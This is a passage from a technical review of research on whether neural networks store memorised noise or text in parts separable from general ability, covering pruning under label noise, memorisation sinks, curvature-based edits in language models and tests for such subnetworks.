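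The theory of benign overfitting suggests why. Retraining makes the smaller network memorise the false labels again, with fewer weights to store them in. In the linear example, errors stored in fewer weak features did more harm to predictions at new points. Pruning may have a similar effect until the network is too small to memorise all the false labels. This would also explain why the critical phase comes earlier when there are more false labels.

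He and colleagues found that test accuracy at the best epoch of each training run hardly fell in the critical phase. The pruned networks could still learn the rule about as well as the full network, and most of the drop in accuracy came later in training, presumably as they memorised false labels.

The recovery is a problem for the simple prediction too, because it also occurred with random pruning, which can't select the weights that hold noise. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the removed weights were the memorising ones. In a further experiment, He and colleagues took networks they had already pruned and retrained, restored the removed weights, set to zero, and continued training with a small step size. The networks from the sweet phase soon overfitted badly, so they had avoided fitting the noise only while they lacked the weights to store it.

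He et al. suggest that sparsity affects how far the weights move from their starting values, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. On MNIST, this distance was greatest around where test accuracy was lowest, and it shrank in the sweet phase. CIFAR-100 showed no clear peak, so distance explains the first fall in test accuracy less well on that dataset.

The starting weights also mattered less than the lottery ticket hypothesis implies. At some sparsities, a pruned ResNet-18 with new random weights beat the same subnetwork with its original starting weights. With new weights, the critical and sweet phases both came at lower sparsity, so as sparsity increased, the reinitialised network could already be recovering while the one with its original starting weights was still getting worse.

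### Does it matter which weights remain?

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) measured training loss separately on true and false labels in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They pruned LeNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets on datasets ranging from MNIST to ImageNet. After each round of pruning, the surviving weights kept their trained values, unlike in a lottery ticket, and only the learning-rate schedule restarted from an earlier point. Every replaced label was false, so the stated percentages of replaced labels are the true noise rates.

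In 11 of 13 settings with label noise, the best pruned network was more accurate on new examples than the full network, and in the other two it was about as accurate. The benefit grew with the share of false labels. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruning raised test accuracy by 5.2 points with 15% false labels, 16.1 points with 30% and 34.6 points with 60%.

The losses show that the pruned networks fitted the false labels much less well than the true ones. The loss for an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the supplied label. In the full VGG-16 networks, the average loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on false labels than on the others. In the best pruned networks, it was 1.38 to 2.97 higher. Since e^−1.38 is about 0.25 and e^−2.97 about 0.05, a false label typically received between a twentieth and a quarter of the probability that a true one did. (These figures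 don't give the share of false labels that the networks still returned, because that depends on which class had the highest probability.)

This looks like what the hypothesis predicts, with the noise disappearing and the rule surviving. But the first rounds of pruning helped a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 to memorise, slightly lowering its loss on the false labels until only about 10% of its weights were left.

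Each round of pruning removes weights and adds training, so Jin and colleagues tested the two separately. They first gave full networks the same extra training without removing weights. With clean labels, these networks did as well as the pruned ones or better. With noisy labels, they did worse in 9 of the 13 settings, and for VGG-16 they trailed by 3.6 to 34.2 points. Having fewer weights therefore mattered when labels were noisy.

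They then trained a series of unpruned networks, each 80% as wide as the one before. With noisy labels, the best of these came within 2.1 points of the best pruned network in every setting, and on MNIST the narrow network was sometimes up to 4 points better. This is strong evidence against the idea that pruning helps by removing a memorising component, because the narrow networks had nothing removed and just had less capacity to memorise noise. For VGG-16, pruning kept an advantage of 1.5 to 1.8 points, which might come from choosing the right weights or from the extra training.

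*Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (2023) shows theoretically that pruning can help without identifying special weights. It studies networks that are pruned before training, when they have not yet learned a rule or memorised any noise. If each neuron keeps a fraction p of its weights, the noise in its response to a new input falls to about √p of its former size, because random contributions from fewer inputs add up to less. Keeping a quarter of the weights would therefore halve the noise. Some neurons lose the signal completely, but training strengthens it enough in the others that the network's overall response to the signal stays about the same.

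### Which examples do pruned networks forget?

Reducing a network's capacity to memorise noise can also reduce its capacity to memorise rare cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that compressing a network can disproportionately harm its predictions on the under-represented long tail of the data. We would expect this from Feldman's theory, in which a network must memorise a rare kind of bird much as it memorises a mislabelled cat.

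Jin and colleagues found that the effect depends on how many weights remain. They scored each training example by the distance between its label and the network's predicted probabilities early in training. High-scoring examples tend to cause large weight updates, and they include both useful unusual cases and labelling errors. On standard datasets with no added noise, pruning to the best sparsity made the network fit these examples better, as measured by training loss. The effect on the highest-scoring 20% was 3.5 to 71 times as large as on the rest.

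Heavier pruning could reverse this. A VGG-16 with 99.08% of its weights pruned fitted the high-scoring CIFAR-10 examples worse than the full network did, but was still more accurate on the test set. Jin and colleagues suspected that some of the examples it no longer fitted were ambiguous or mislabelled, so they added false labels in the experiments above.

On data with added false labels, they also tried leaving out the training examples that the best pruned network misclassified. This improved generalisation about as much as pruning did. These examples therefore did more harm than good overall, because false labels were common enough that removing them helped more than losing the rare but correct examples hurt. This doesn't mean that a pruned network can distinguish a false label from a rare but correct one.

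### Sorting the weights at every step

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust early-learning*, tried to prevent memorisation during training instead of removing it afterwards. They drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis for the idea that only some weights matter for generalisation. They call these weights the critical parameters and argue that the non-critical ones tend to fit false labels.

The method scores each weight by

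|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the training loss. This product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, and He and colleagues used the same score for one of their pruning methods. At each training step, weights with high scores count as critical and receive the usual gradient update. As Wei and colleagues describe the rule, the others receive only weight decay, so they shrink slightly whatever their gradient.

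Suppose a network has four weights and the method treats the top two as critical. The step size is 0.1. For simplicity, weight decay applies only to the other two weights and shrinks each by 1%.

| Weight | Gradient | Score | Group | After an ordinary step | After the modified step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Critical | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 | Critical | 0.33 | 0.33 |
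| −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | Non-critical | −0.09 | −0.0495 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | Non-critical | 0.799 | 0.792 |

The third weight has the largest gradient, and an ordinary step would almost double its size. The method shrinks it instead because it is still small. The method therefore makes it hard for small weights to grow, which limits how much of the network can be used to fit the labels.

The score doesn't distinguish true labels from false ones, because L includes both. Early in training, image classifiers learn mostly from the true labels, so weights with high scores probably help the network learn the rule. Once the network fits most of the true labels, their gradients become small, and a large weight that helps to fit a false label could easily count as critical. This may be why Xia and colleagues present the method as an improvement to early stopping, which ends training before the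 network has memorised much of the noise.

*Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) compares robust early-learning with standard training under four kinds of label noise, with five runs for each result. The table shows the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
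|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class equally likely | −0.4 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Confusion between similar classes | +0.1 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +2.1 |
| Switch to a neighbouring class | 0.0 | −0.2 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| Errors that depend on the image | −0.4 | −1.3 | +5.1 | +3.7 |

The method clearly helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. At 80% noise, with any wrong class equally likely, it gained only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 1.7 on CIFAR-10. It also did slightly worse than standard training on two large collections of photographs with naturally occurring label errors, though each of those results is from a single run. If networks generally had a group of weights that fitted the noise, and the score could find it, we would expect more consistent gains.

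### Are the gains due to the sorting?

The method always produces two groups, whether or not the network has two kinds of weight. It also sorts the weights again at every step, so a weight can be critical at one step and non-critical at the next. To show that the sorting matters, researchers would need to compare it with random groups of the same size that get the same updates. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the gains come from restricting updates in general.

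Wang and colleagues object that classifying each weight as either important or redundant loses useful information. Their method splits every weight into a sum, w = σ + γ, where σ is meant to fit the true labels and γ the false ones. After training, they discard γ. The training loss depends only on w, so its gradient is the same for σ and γ, and only two added penalties distinguish them. One keeps γ small at first and then relaxes. The other limits changes in σ between epochs more strongly as training continues. In effect, σ keeps what the network learned early, and γ takes up more of what it learns later.

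This method beat robust early-learning in all 16 comparisons in the table, by about half a point to five points. Every weight has a share of both the rule and the noise. The method's success fits the view that the two can be separated without occupying separate parts of the network, though the method creates the separation through its penalties instead of finding one that ordinary training produced.

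Other methods reduce memorisation without dividing the weights. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) adds a term to the loss that counteracts the influence of false labels on the gradient. The network then continued to learn from the clean examples and, judged by true labels, reached high accuracy on both the clean and the falsely labelled examples. By contrast, *Label-Noise Resistant Learning via Optimal Brain Damage Masking* (2025) masks connections with low importance scores in a fully connected layer during training, so that gradients from false labels have fewer routes back through the network.

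Switching off neurons at random can also help. Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, trained networks with 35% label noise and applied dropout, which switches off random neurons, to every layer in both training and prediction. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs with natural labelling errors, these networks had higher validation accuracy than ordinary ones. They were also sparser. In the first fully connected layer of the MNIST network, the share of neurons that barely responded to any test image rose from 9% to 51% with dropout. Since dropout picks neurons at random, a network can become sparser and more resistant to false labels without anyone identifying which neurons hold the noise.

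## Can memorised text be separated from general ability in language models?

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model has memorised a passage if it can continue it word for word where knowledge of the language alone would allow many continuations. Memorised passages have usually appeared many times in the training data. Most are well-formed text, such as famous quotations, so unlike false labels they contain no errors for the model to unlearn.

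A developer may want to remove a memorised passage from a model because the passage contains private details or copyrighted text. If the model stored its memorised passages in a separate component, the developer could delete that component without changing the rest of the model.

To test for memorisation, researchers usually give the model the start of a passage, let it pick the most probable token at every step, and check whether the next 32 or so tokens match the original. They also measure the passage's average loss per token, which can reveal partial memorisation. Perplexity is another way to express this average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

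### Neurons found after training

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small fully connected network called the MLP. Researchers looking for memorised text often examine the hidden neurons of the MLPs.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five ways of finding the neurons responsible for a memorised passage. In one test, they stored sentences in neurons they had chosen, so that they could check whether each method found those neurons. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only the outgoing weights of a small random set of neurons until the model had memorised it. In the other test, they switched off the neurons that each method picked for a passage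 the model had memorised in ordinary training.

Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns an on/off mask for the neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, removing the 0.5% of neurons it identified made the model lose 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average. But removing these neurons also damaged other memorised passages, and none of the methods erased one passage cleanly.

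That is a problem for a developer who wants to delete one passage, but not necessarily for the hypothesis, since a memorising component could help reproduce many passages. The hypothesis depends more on whether the model can still handle ordinary text without these neurons.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan tested this with Hard Concrete and with integrated gradients, another of the five methods, which uses gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution. They trained models of about 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Each model was trained on 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each, so the repeated stories made up about 39% of its training examples. They left the repeated stories unchanged in one version of the data and attached a string of random tokens to each in the other.

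Removing neurons worked much better for memorised random tokens than for memorised natural stories. With integrated gradients, the model forgot the random tokens with little damage to its predictions on new stories. It forgot the natural stories less, and its predictions were damaged more. Hard Concrete also did more damage when the memorised text was natural.

Ghosal and colleagues measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the repeated text, which may explain part of the difference in forgetting. A model that has completely forgotten a random token must guess from its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss would be ln(50,000), or about 10.8. A simple story is much easier to predict, even for a model that has never seen it, so the loss has less room to rise. This way of measuring forgetting can't explain why removing natural stories did more damage to the model's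 predictions on new stories.

The random tokens are the closer match to false labels, because nothing else in the data helps to predict them. The loss on repeated natural stories fell at the same time as the loss on new ones, whereas image classifiers mostly fit false labels after learning the general pattern.

### Why training might mix the two

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect entanglement. They analyse a two-layer linear network, which multiplies a passage's features x by a single matrix W. The network is trained on many passages once each and on one passage repeatedly. The features have a general part, which carries meaning, and a private part. The private part of the repeated passage is perpendicular to the private parts of all the others. Let W* be the smallest-norm matrix that fits the other passages, and assume it uses only general features. Let Δ be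 the change in output needed to memorise the repeated passage.

The network could store the passage separately by adding a term to W* that responds only to the private part. If the private part has length 1, the sum of squared weights then grows by ‖Δ‖². Alternatively, it could spread the change over the k general directions that W* already uses and one new direction. If the strength of each direction grows by at most ‖Δ‖/(k + 1), the sum of squared weights grows by at most

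2Σσ_i‖Δ‖/(k + 1) + ‖Δ‖²/(k + 1),

where the σ_i are the original strengths, which the theorem assumes are small. With ‖Δ‖ = 2, k = 9 and every σ_i = 0.05, this is 0.58, compared with 4 for separate storage. From a suitable starting point, gradient descent with very small steps reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, so it won't end at the separate solution.

The argument relies on a mixed solution that adds only 0.58 to the sum of squared weights, but such a solution often cannot fit all the data. The added weights must leave the outputs for the other passages unchanged, so they can respond only to the part of x that is not a combination of the other passages' features. If the general and private parts of x each have length 1, this remaining part has a squared length of at most 2. Memorising the passage then adds at least ‖Δ‖²/2 = 2 to the sum of squared weights. The solution with the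 smallest sum may still use general features, but no more than it uses private ones. If the general part of x is a combination of the other passages' features, separate storage gives the smallest sum.

The theorem makes some mixing plausible, but it doesn't show how much to expect in a real model. It is also about directions rather than individual neurons, so even the separate solution could involve every neuron.

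### Confining repeated text to chosen neurons

If ordinary training mixes memorisation with general ability, a developer could try to keep them apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tried gradient masking. They divided the neurons of each MLP into a memorisation group and a general group. Repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons, and all other stories updated only the general neurons.

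This failed in two ways. The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, even with all its neurons switched on. Repeated stories also teach grammar and vocabulary, and the general neurons could no longer learn from them. Removing the memorisation neurons made these predictions even worse, and this effect grew during training.

The second failure is surprising, because the memorisation neurons had never trained on the other stories. It occurs because gradient masking restricts only the updates. Both groups still contribute to every prediction, so the general neurons learn to adjust to whatever the memorisation neurons produce. Suppose the right score for some token is 1 and the memorisation neurons add 0.3. The general neurons then learn to supply 0.7, and the score drops to 0.7 when the memorisation neurons are removed. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

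They prove in a simplified linear model that removing the memorisation neurons doesn't give the network that training without the repeated passage would have produced. The difference between the two is at least proportional to

Nγ(1 − γ)^N,

where γ is the step size and N is the number of steps since the memorisation neurons last changed. The proof requires all the passages to have overlapping features, so that the memorisation neurons also respond to ordinary text. With γ = 0.01, the bound grows until N is about 100 and then shrinks towards zero. It therefore shows how co-adaptation can start, but not that it keeps growing throughout training, as it did in the experiment.

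### Memorisation sinks

Their second design adapts Maini and colleagues' example-tied dropout. In each MLP, 70% of the neurons are shared and the other 30% are memorisation sinks, which the researchers switch off after training. Each passage has an identifier that switches on a fixed 30% of the sinks.

Unlike in the image experiments, passages have to share sinks, because there are far more passages than sinks. An MLP in the 344-million-weight model has 4,096 hidden neurons, of which about 1,230 are sinks. Each passage uses about 370 of these sinks, and two passages share about 110.

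The shared neurons can also memorise text, and Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference between passages to weaken what they memorise. When a model trains on a repeated passage, it becomes more likely to reproduce that passage word for word. Training on other text then partly undoes the change. General patterns survive because many passages reinforce them. The shared neurons are active for all text, so they are fully exposed to this interference. A sink is less exposed because it is active for only 30% of passages.

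In a simplified version of their calculation, each viewing of a passage raises the score of its next token by 1 unit in both groups of neurons, and each step on other text lowers it by 0.02 in the neurons that are active. In 1,000 steps that include 25 viewings, the shared neurons gain 25 − 975 × 0.02 = 5.5 units. The passage's sinks gain 25 − 0.3 × 975 × 0.02 = 19.15. As the sinks learn the passage, its training loss also falls, so later viewings change the shared neurons less.

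Ghosal and colleagues checked this by showing a model the same story every 40 steps. Under ordinary training, the model kept learning and forgetting the story, with large swings in its loss. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

Evidence from ordinary language models partly supports this account. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimated how different training data changed the loss on memorised passages at saved stages of training in the Pythia models. For memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other text tended to push the loss back up, mainly through the lower layers. This effect was small on average for those that appeared five times or fewer. Sinks might therefore capture heavily repeated passages better than the few that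 a model memorises after one or two occurrences.

With the sinks switched off, the TinyStories model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, whereas the ordinary model's loss was close to zero. The shared neurons had therefore learned from the repeated stories and memorised some of their exact wording, but much less than the ordinary model had.

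Larger models gave similar results. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 360 million weights on a billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion weights on two billion tokens. They mixed 5,000 repeated stories from the TinyStories dataset into the training data, which was mostly general text. Under ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the repeats.

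Closing half of the gap leaves a good deal of memorisation. Suppose the loss on new stories is 1.6, which means a typical probability of 20% for the right token. A loss 200 times lower means 99%. Halfway between the two losses, the probability is about 45%, so the shared neurons would still predict the repeated stories much better than new ones. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether deliberate attempts could extract the stories.

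The method also depends on giving repeats of a passage the same identifier. In the small models, it still worked when up to 10% of viewings had the wrong identifier, but it isolated memorisation much less well at 50%. For the larger models, the identifier was a hash of each document's tokens, a number computed from its exact contents. A copy with one changed word would normally get a different hash and so different sinks, which could be a problem for web text, where many copies are inexact.

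### Removing flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied models trained in the ordinary way and looked for memorisation in directions in weight space instead of neurons. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. In a direction with curvature h, moving the weights a small distance δ raises the loss by about hδ²/2.

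Earlier research linked memorisation to directions with high curvature, because a slight change in certain weights can make a model lose a memorised example. But these directions differ between examples. Suppose a direction that all text uses has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and a direction that stores one passage has a curvature of 50 for that passage and 0 for the others. Averaged over all 1,000, the shared direction has a curvature of 1 and the other only 0.05. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages first.

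To estimate average curvature, Merullo and colleagues recorded the activations that enter a weight matrix W and the gradients that come back to it, over about 20 million tokens. They found the main directions of the activations (v_j, with strengths μ_j) and of the gradients (u_i, with strengths λ_i). These divide W into components of size u_iᵀWv_j, each with a curvature of about λ_iμ_j. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up a set share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, so a 60% share keeps only the first component.

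They applied this to three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, and compared it with two other edits. One, balanced subnet, uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to remove. The other keeps only the strongest components of a weight matrix, found by singular value decomposition (SVD) without using any data. The table shows how often the model still reproduced a passage exactly, and its perplexity on other text.

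| Edit | Training passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

After balanced subnet removed weights, the model still recited most of the quotations, none of which were on the list the method learned from. The removed weights were evidently tied to that list, or to text like it. The curvature edit works on memorised text in general. It measures curvature without the list, though Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

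The SVD edit did about as well on this model, so the advantage may not come from curvature. In a model with a billion weights, the curvature edit removed more of the memorised quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit, at a similar perplexity.

Like Liu and Lu's frequency filtration, the curvature edit and the SVD edit separate directions to which many neurons contribute, rather than removing neurons. Both edits also reduce the model's accuracy on other tasks.

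| Task | Before the curvature edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Trivia, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The edit left logical reasoning mostly intact but impaired arithmetic and recall of facts. In one maths problem, the edited model worked through every step correctly, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact hardly changed. If few passages use a fact, the direction that stores it is flat on average, like one that stores a quotation. This fits Feldman's argument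 about rare cases.

The arithmetic result is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it rarely needs for other text. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In either case, low average curvature marks what the model rarely uses, which includes more than memorised text. Balanced subnet did much less harm, with scores of 76.6% on trivia from memory and 61.0% on school maths, but it left most of the quotations in place.

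The same edit did better on false labels. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures, then edited its first and last layers. After the edit, the network gave 3.5% of these pictures their random label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a network trained without the random labels. This is good evidence that ordinary training can leave a rule and false labels in largely separable directions. Removing memorised passages from the text model didn't improve its predictions of other text, perhaps because those passages contained no errors to mislead it.

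### How easily recitation breaks

Fairly slight damage to a model can sharply reduce exact recitation, because every token must be right. If a model has a 93% chance of getting each token right, and the chances are independent, it will get 32 in a row right only about 10% of the time.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained an on/off switch for each head, aiming to switch off as many as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. The number of passages that the model reproduced from memory fell from 5,540 to 473 (91.5%), while its perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

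Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation even more, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82. The drop in recitation alone is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the passages. The more interesting result is that the model still predicted Wikipedia text well after losing most of its heads and most of its recitation. However, the heads were chosen for that kind of text, so the better perplexity may partly reflect specialisation.

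When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set of 558 heads. Removing these heads reduced recitation to 1,133 passages without lowering accuracy on the test. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, since removing different sets works. Alternatively, the heads may store none of the passages and only help the model retrieve what the MLPs store.

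Eichin and colleagues could stop recitation with far smaller changes. They identified the weights that had done most to lower the loss on 64 memorised passages, excluding those that represent input tokens. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, zeroing at most 0.02% of them stopped almost all recitation of these passages. The smaller of these edits changed the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion weights, changing one attention head was enough. Eichin and colleagues compare this with *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* by Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), who got a similar result by retraining one head of a small model.

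The head probably does something that every recitation needs, such as picking out earlier tokens that identify the passage, rather than storing all of these passages itself. Ablating it would then stop recitation even if the stored text remained elsewhere in the model. Eichin and colleagues found that the influence of memorised passages was spread across the model, with a peak in the lower layers.

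When they ran the same models themselves, between 10% and 20% of the passages on a published list of memorised text failed the test, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and software. This suggests that recitation is fragile, so an edit may stop it by slightly disturbing the model, without erasing the memorised text.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. After each edit, they generated 21 continuations with several methods, including random sampling, and counted a passage as recoverable if any of them came close to the original. Their method changes a neuron's outgoing weights and leaves its activation alone, because a neuron can contribute to several features and switching it off would remove them all. With at most five such changes per passage, 24.45% of 634 passages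 in OLMo-7B were still recoverable. An earlier method left 32.02% recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes.

### Neurons that switch between recall and reasoning

In some experiments, a memorised answer conflicts with a rule, which is closer to the problem of false labels. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to add four numbers. If the last two numbers were one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497, the model had to output a fixed code instead of the sum. They stopped training when the model gave the code for some new questions with these pairs and the correct sum for others.

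Swapping the first two numbers sometimes changed which answer the model gave, so Huang and colleagues could compare its activations on almost identical questions. They found the neurons, mostly in the later layers, whose activations best predicted whether the model would give the sum or the code. They then shifted those activations towards their typical values for the other answer. The model then gave the sum in 70.3% of cases where it had given the code, and the code in 67.6% of cases where it had given the sum.

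They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, a larger model, to which they added a small set of trainable weights. After they retrained these weights from a new random start, the neurons they had already found still moved the output towards the sum in 77.1% of cases and towards the code in 57.4%. Neurons from a different task, working out the colours of animals, produced the sum in only 15.4% of cases. The neurons therefore don't look like part of a general memorising component.

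The results also don't show that the neurons store the codes or the rule for addition. When a model gives two different answers, its activations must differ somewhere before the output, and shifting those activations can change the answer even if the knowledge behind it is stored elsewhere. Huang and colleagues also shifted random neurons, by random amounts up to the largest shift they had used on any chosen neuron, and the model then never gave the sum or the code. A control this disruptive can't show whether the chosen neurons are special. Shifting random neurons by the same amounts as the chosen ones would be a fairer test.

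## What tests would show that such a subnetwork exists?

A group of neurons that predicts well by itself could be a separate generalising component, but it could also be one of many interchangeable groups, or the search that found it could have created it. A convincing demonstration must meet five conditions, each ruling out a different alternative.

1. The generalising part works alone. With everything else switched off, it predicts new examples correctly and gives the true labels of mislabelled training examples. This rules out neurons that only assist a rule held elsewhere.
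2. Damage is selective in both directions. Removing the generalising part ruins predictions on new examples but leaves the false labels in place, and removing the memorising part does the opposite. This rules out the possibility that false labels are simply easier to disturb.
3. The generalising part is small, and it does better than random groups of the same size. This rules out a network full of copies, in which almost any group would do.
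4. Repeated searches and repeated training runs agree. This rules out a lucky find.
5. Researchers can pick out the part without using true labels. This rules out the possibility that those labels taught it the rule.

A subnetwork may fail when run alone because of co-adaptation, in which its neurons come to depend on the output of neurons outside it during training. Researchers could check for this by holding the outside neurons at their average activation instead of at zero.

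### The scores to expect

Suppose a network has fitted all its training labels, 20% of which are false, in a ten-class task. The scores of the ideal parts follow from their definitions. The full network's test accuracy and the last row are invented for contrast.

| | All training labels | True training labels | False training labels | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
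| Ideal generalising part | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ideal memorising part | 28% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Either half of an entangled network | 92% | 97% | 70% | 82% |

The memorising part in the table stores only the false labels and performs at chance on everything else. A part that had also memorised the true labels would score 100% in the first three columns but only about 10% on the test set. Low test accuracy is therefore the better evidence that a part lacks the rule.

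The first column can be misleading because a piece of an entangled network that returned 88% of the true labels and 48% of the false ones would score 80% overall, the same as the ideal generalising part.

If the two parts make up the whole network, removing one leaves the other, so the table also gives the expected scores after each removal. Usually, though, some neurons belong to neither part. If those neurons hold further copies of the rule, removing the generalising part does little harm, even though that part works alone.

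The comparison with random groups matters for the same reason. Doimo and colleagues found that about 100 randomly chosen neurons in a layer of 512 performed nearly as well as the whole layer, so the same result from 100 carefully chosen neurons would not have shown that those neurons were special. As with polarisation, a score means little until we know what neurons with no special role would get. A chosen group that is no better than random has about a 1% chance of beating 99 random groups of the same size. The random groups should also be about as active as the chosen one.

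### How much overlap to expect by chance

Researchers can search the same trained network twice, using different halves of the data, and compare the neurons they find. Two subsets chosen independently at random, containing fractions a and b of the network's neurons, would share a fraction ab of the network on average.

If two searches each selected 200 of a network's 1,000 neurons at random, they would share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the network on average, or 40 neurons, with a standard deviation of about 5. An overlap of 45 could therefore easily arise by chance, but an overlap of 160 would be good evidence that both searches had found the same subnetwork.

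The same formula applies to the overlap between a generalising part and a memorising part. If they hold 30% and 50% of 1,000 neurons, they should share about 150 by chance. An overlap well below 150 suggests specialisation, unless the selection method forced the two parts to differ, as Liu and Lu's did.

Comparing separate training runs is less direct, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so neuron 14 in one network has no particular counterpart in another. Researchers can instead compare the subnetwork's size, the layers it occupies and its scores. The active subnetworks in Merrill and colleagues' five parity networks were stable in this sense, as they were all of similar size.

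### When the search does the learning

The most serious problem with this kind of evidence is that a search can create the subnetwork it is supposed to find. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed this in untrained networks. They applied masks that set some of the random starting weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. With random masks, accuracy on MNIST stayed at the 10% expected from guessing.

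They then trained a copy of the network and used it to choose the mask, keeping the weights that ended up large and had the same sign as at the start. When they applied this mask to the untrained network, accuracy rose to as much as 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. It reached 86% and 41% when they also replaced each kept weight with a constant of the same sign.

Learning the mask directly worked much better. Zhou and colleagues gave every weight a probability of being kept and used gradient descent to adjust these probabilities while leaving the weights unchanged. This produced accuracies of up to 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Using weights of constant magnitude, and rescaling them to make up for the removed ones, raised these to 98.0% and 76.5%. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

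Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their algorithm gives each weight a score s and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer. For a weight w that leads from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

s ← s − α (∂L/∂I_v) Z_u w,

where Z_u is the output of u, I_v is the total input to v, L is the loss and α is the step size. If Z_u is 2, w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.3, the score rises by 0.3α, because this weight pushes v in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure is ordinary gradient-based learning, except that it adjusts which weights to keep instead of their values.

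A mask that kept 30% of the 69 million random weights in a Wide ResNet-50 scored 73.3% on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the mask kept. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) also found masks for translation that reached 98% and 92% of the performance of two trained models, although they used a pretrained layer to represent the words.

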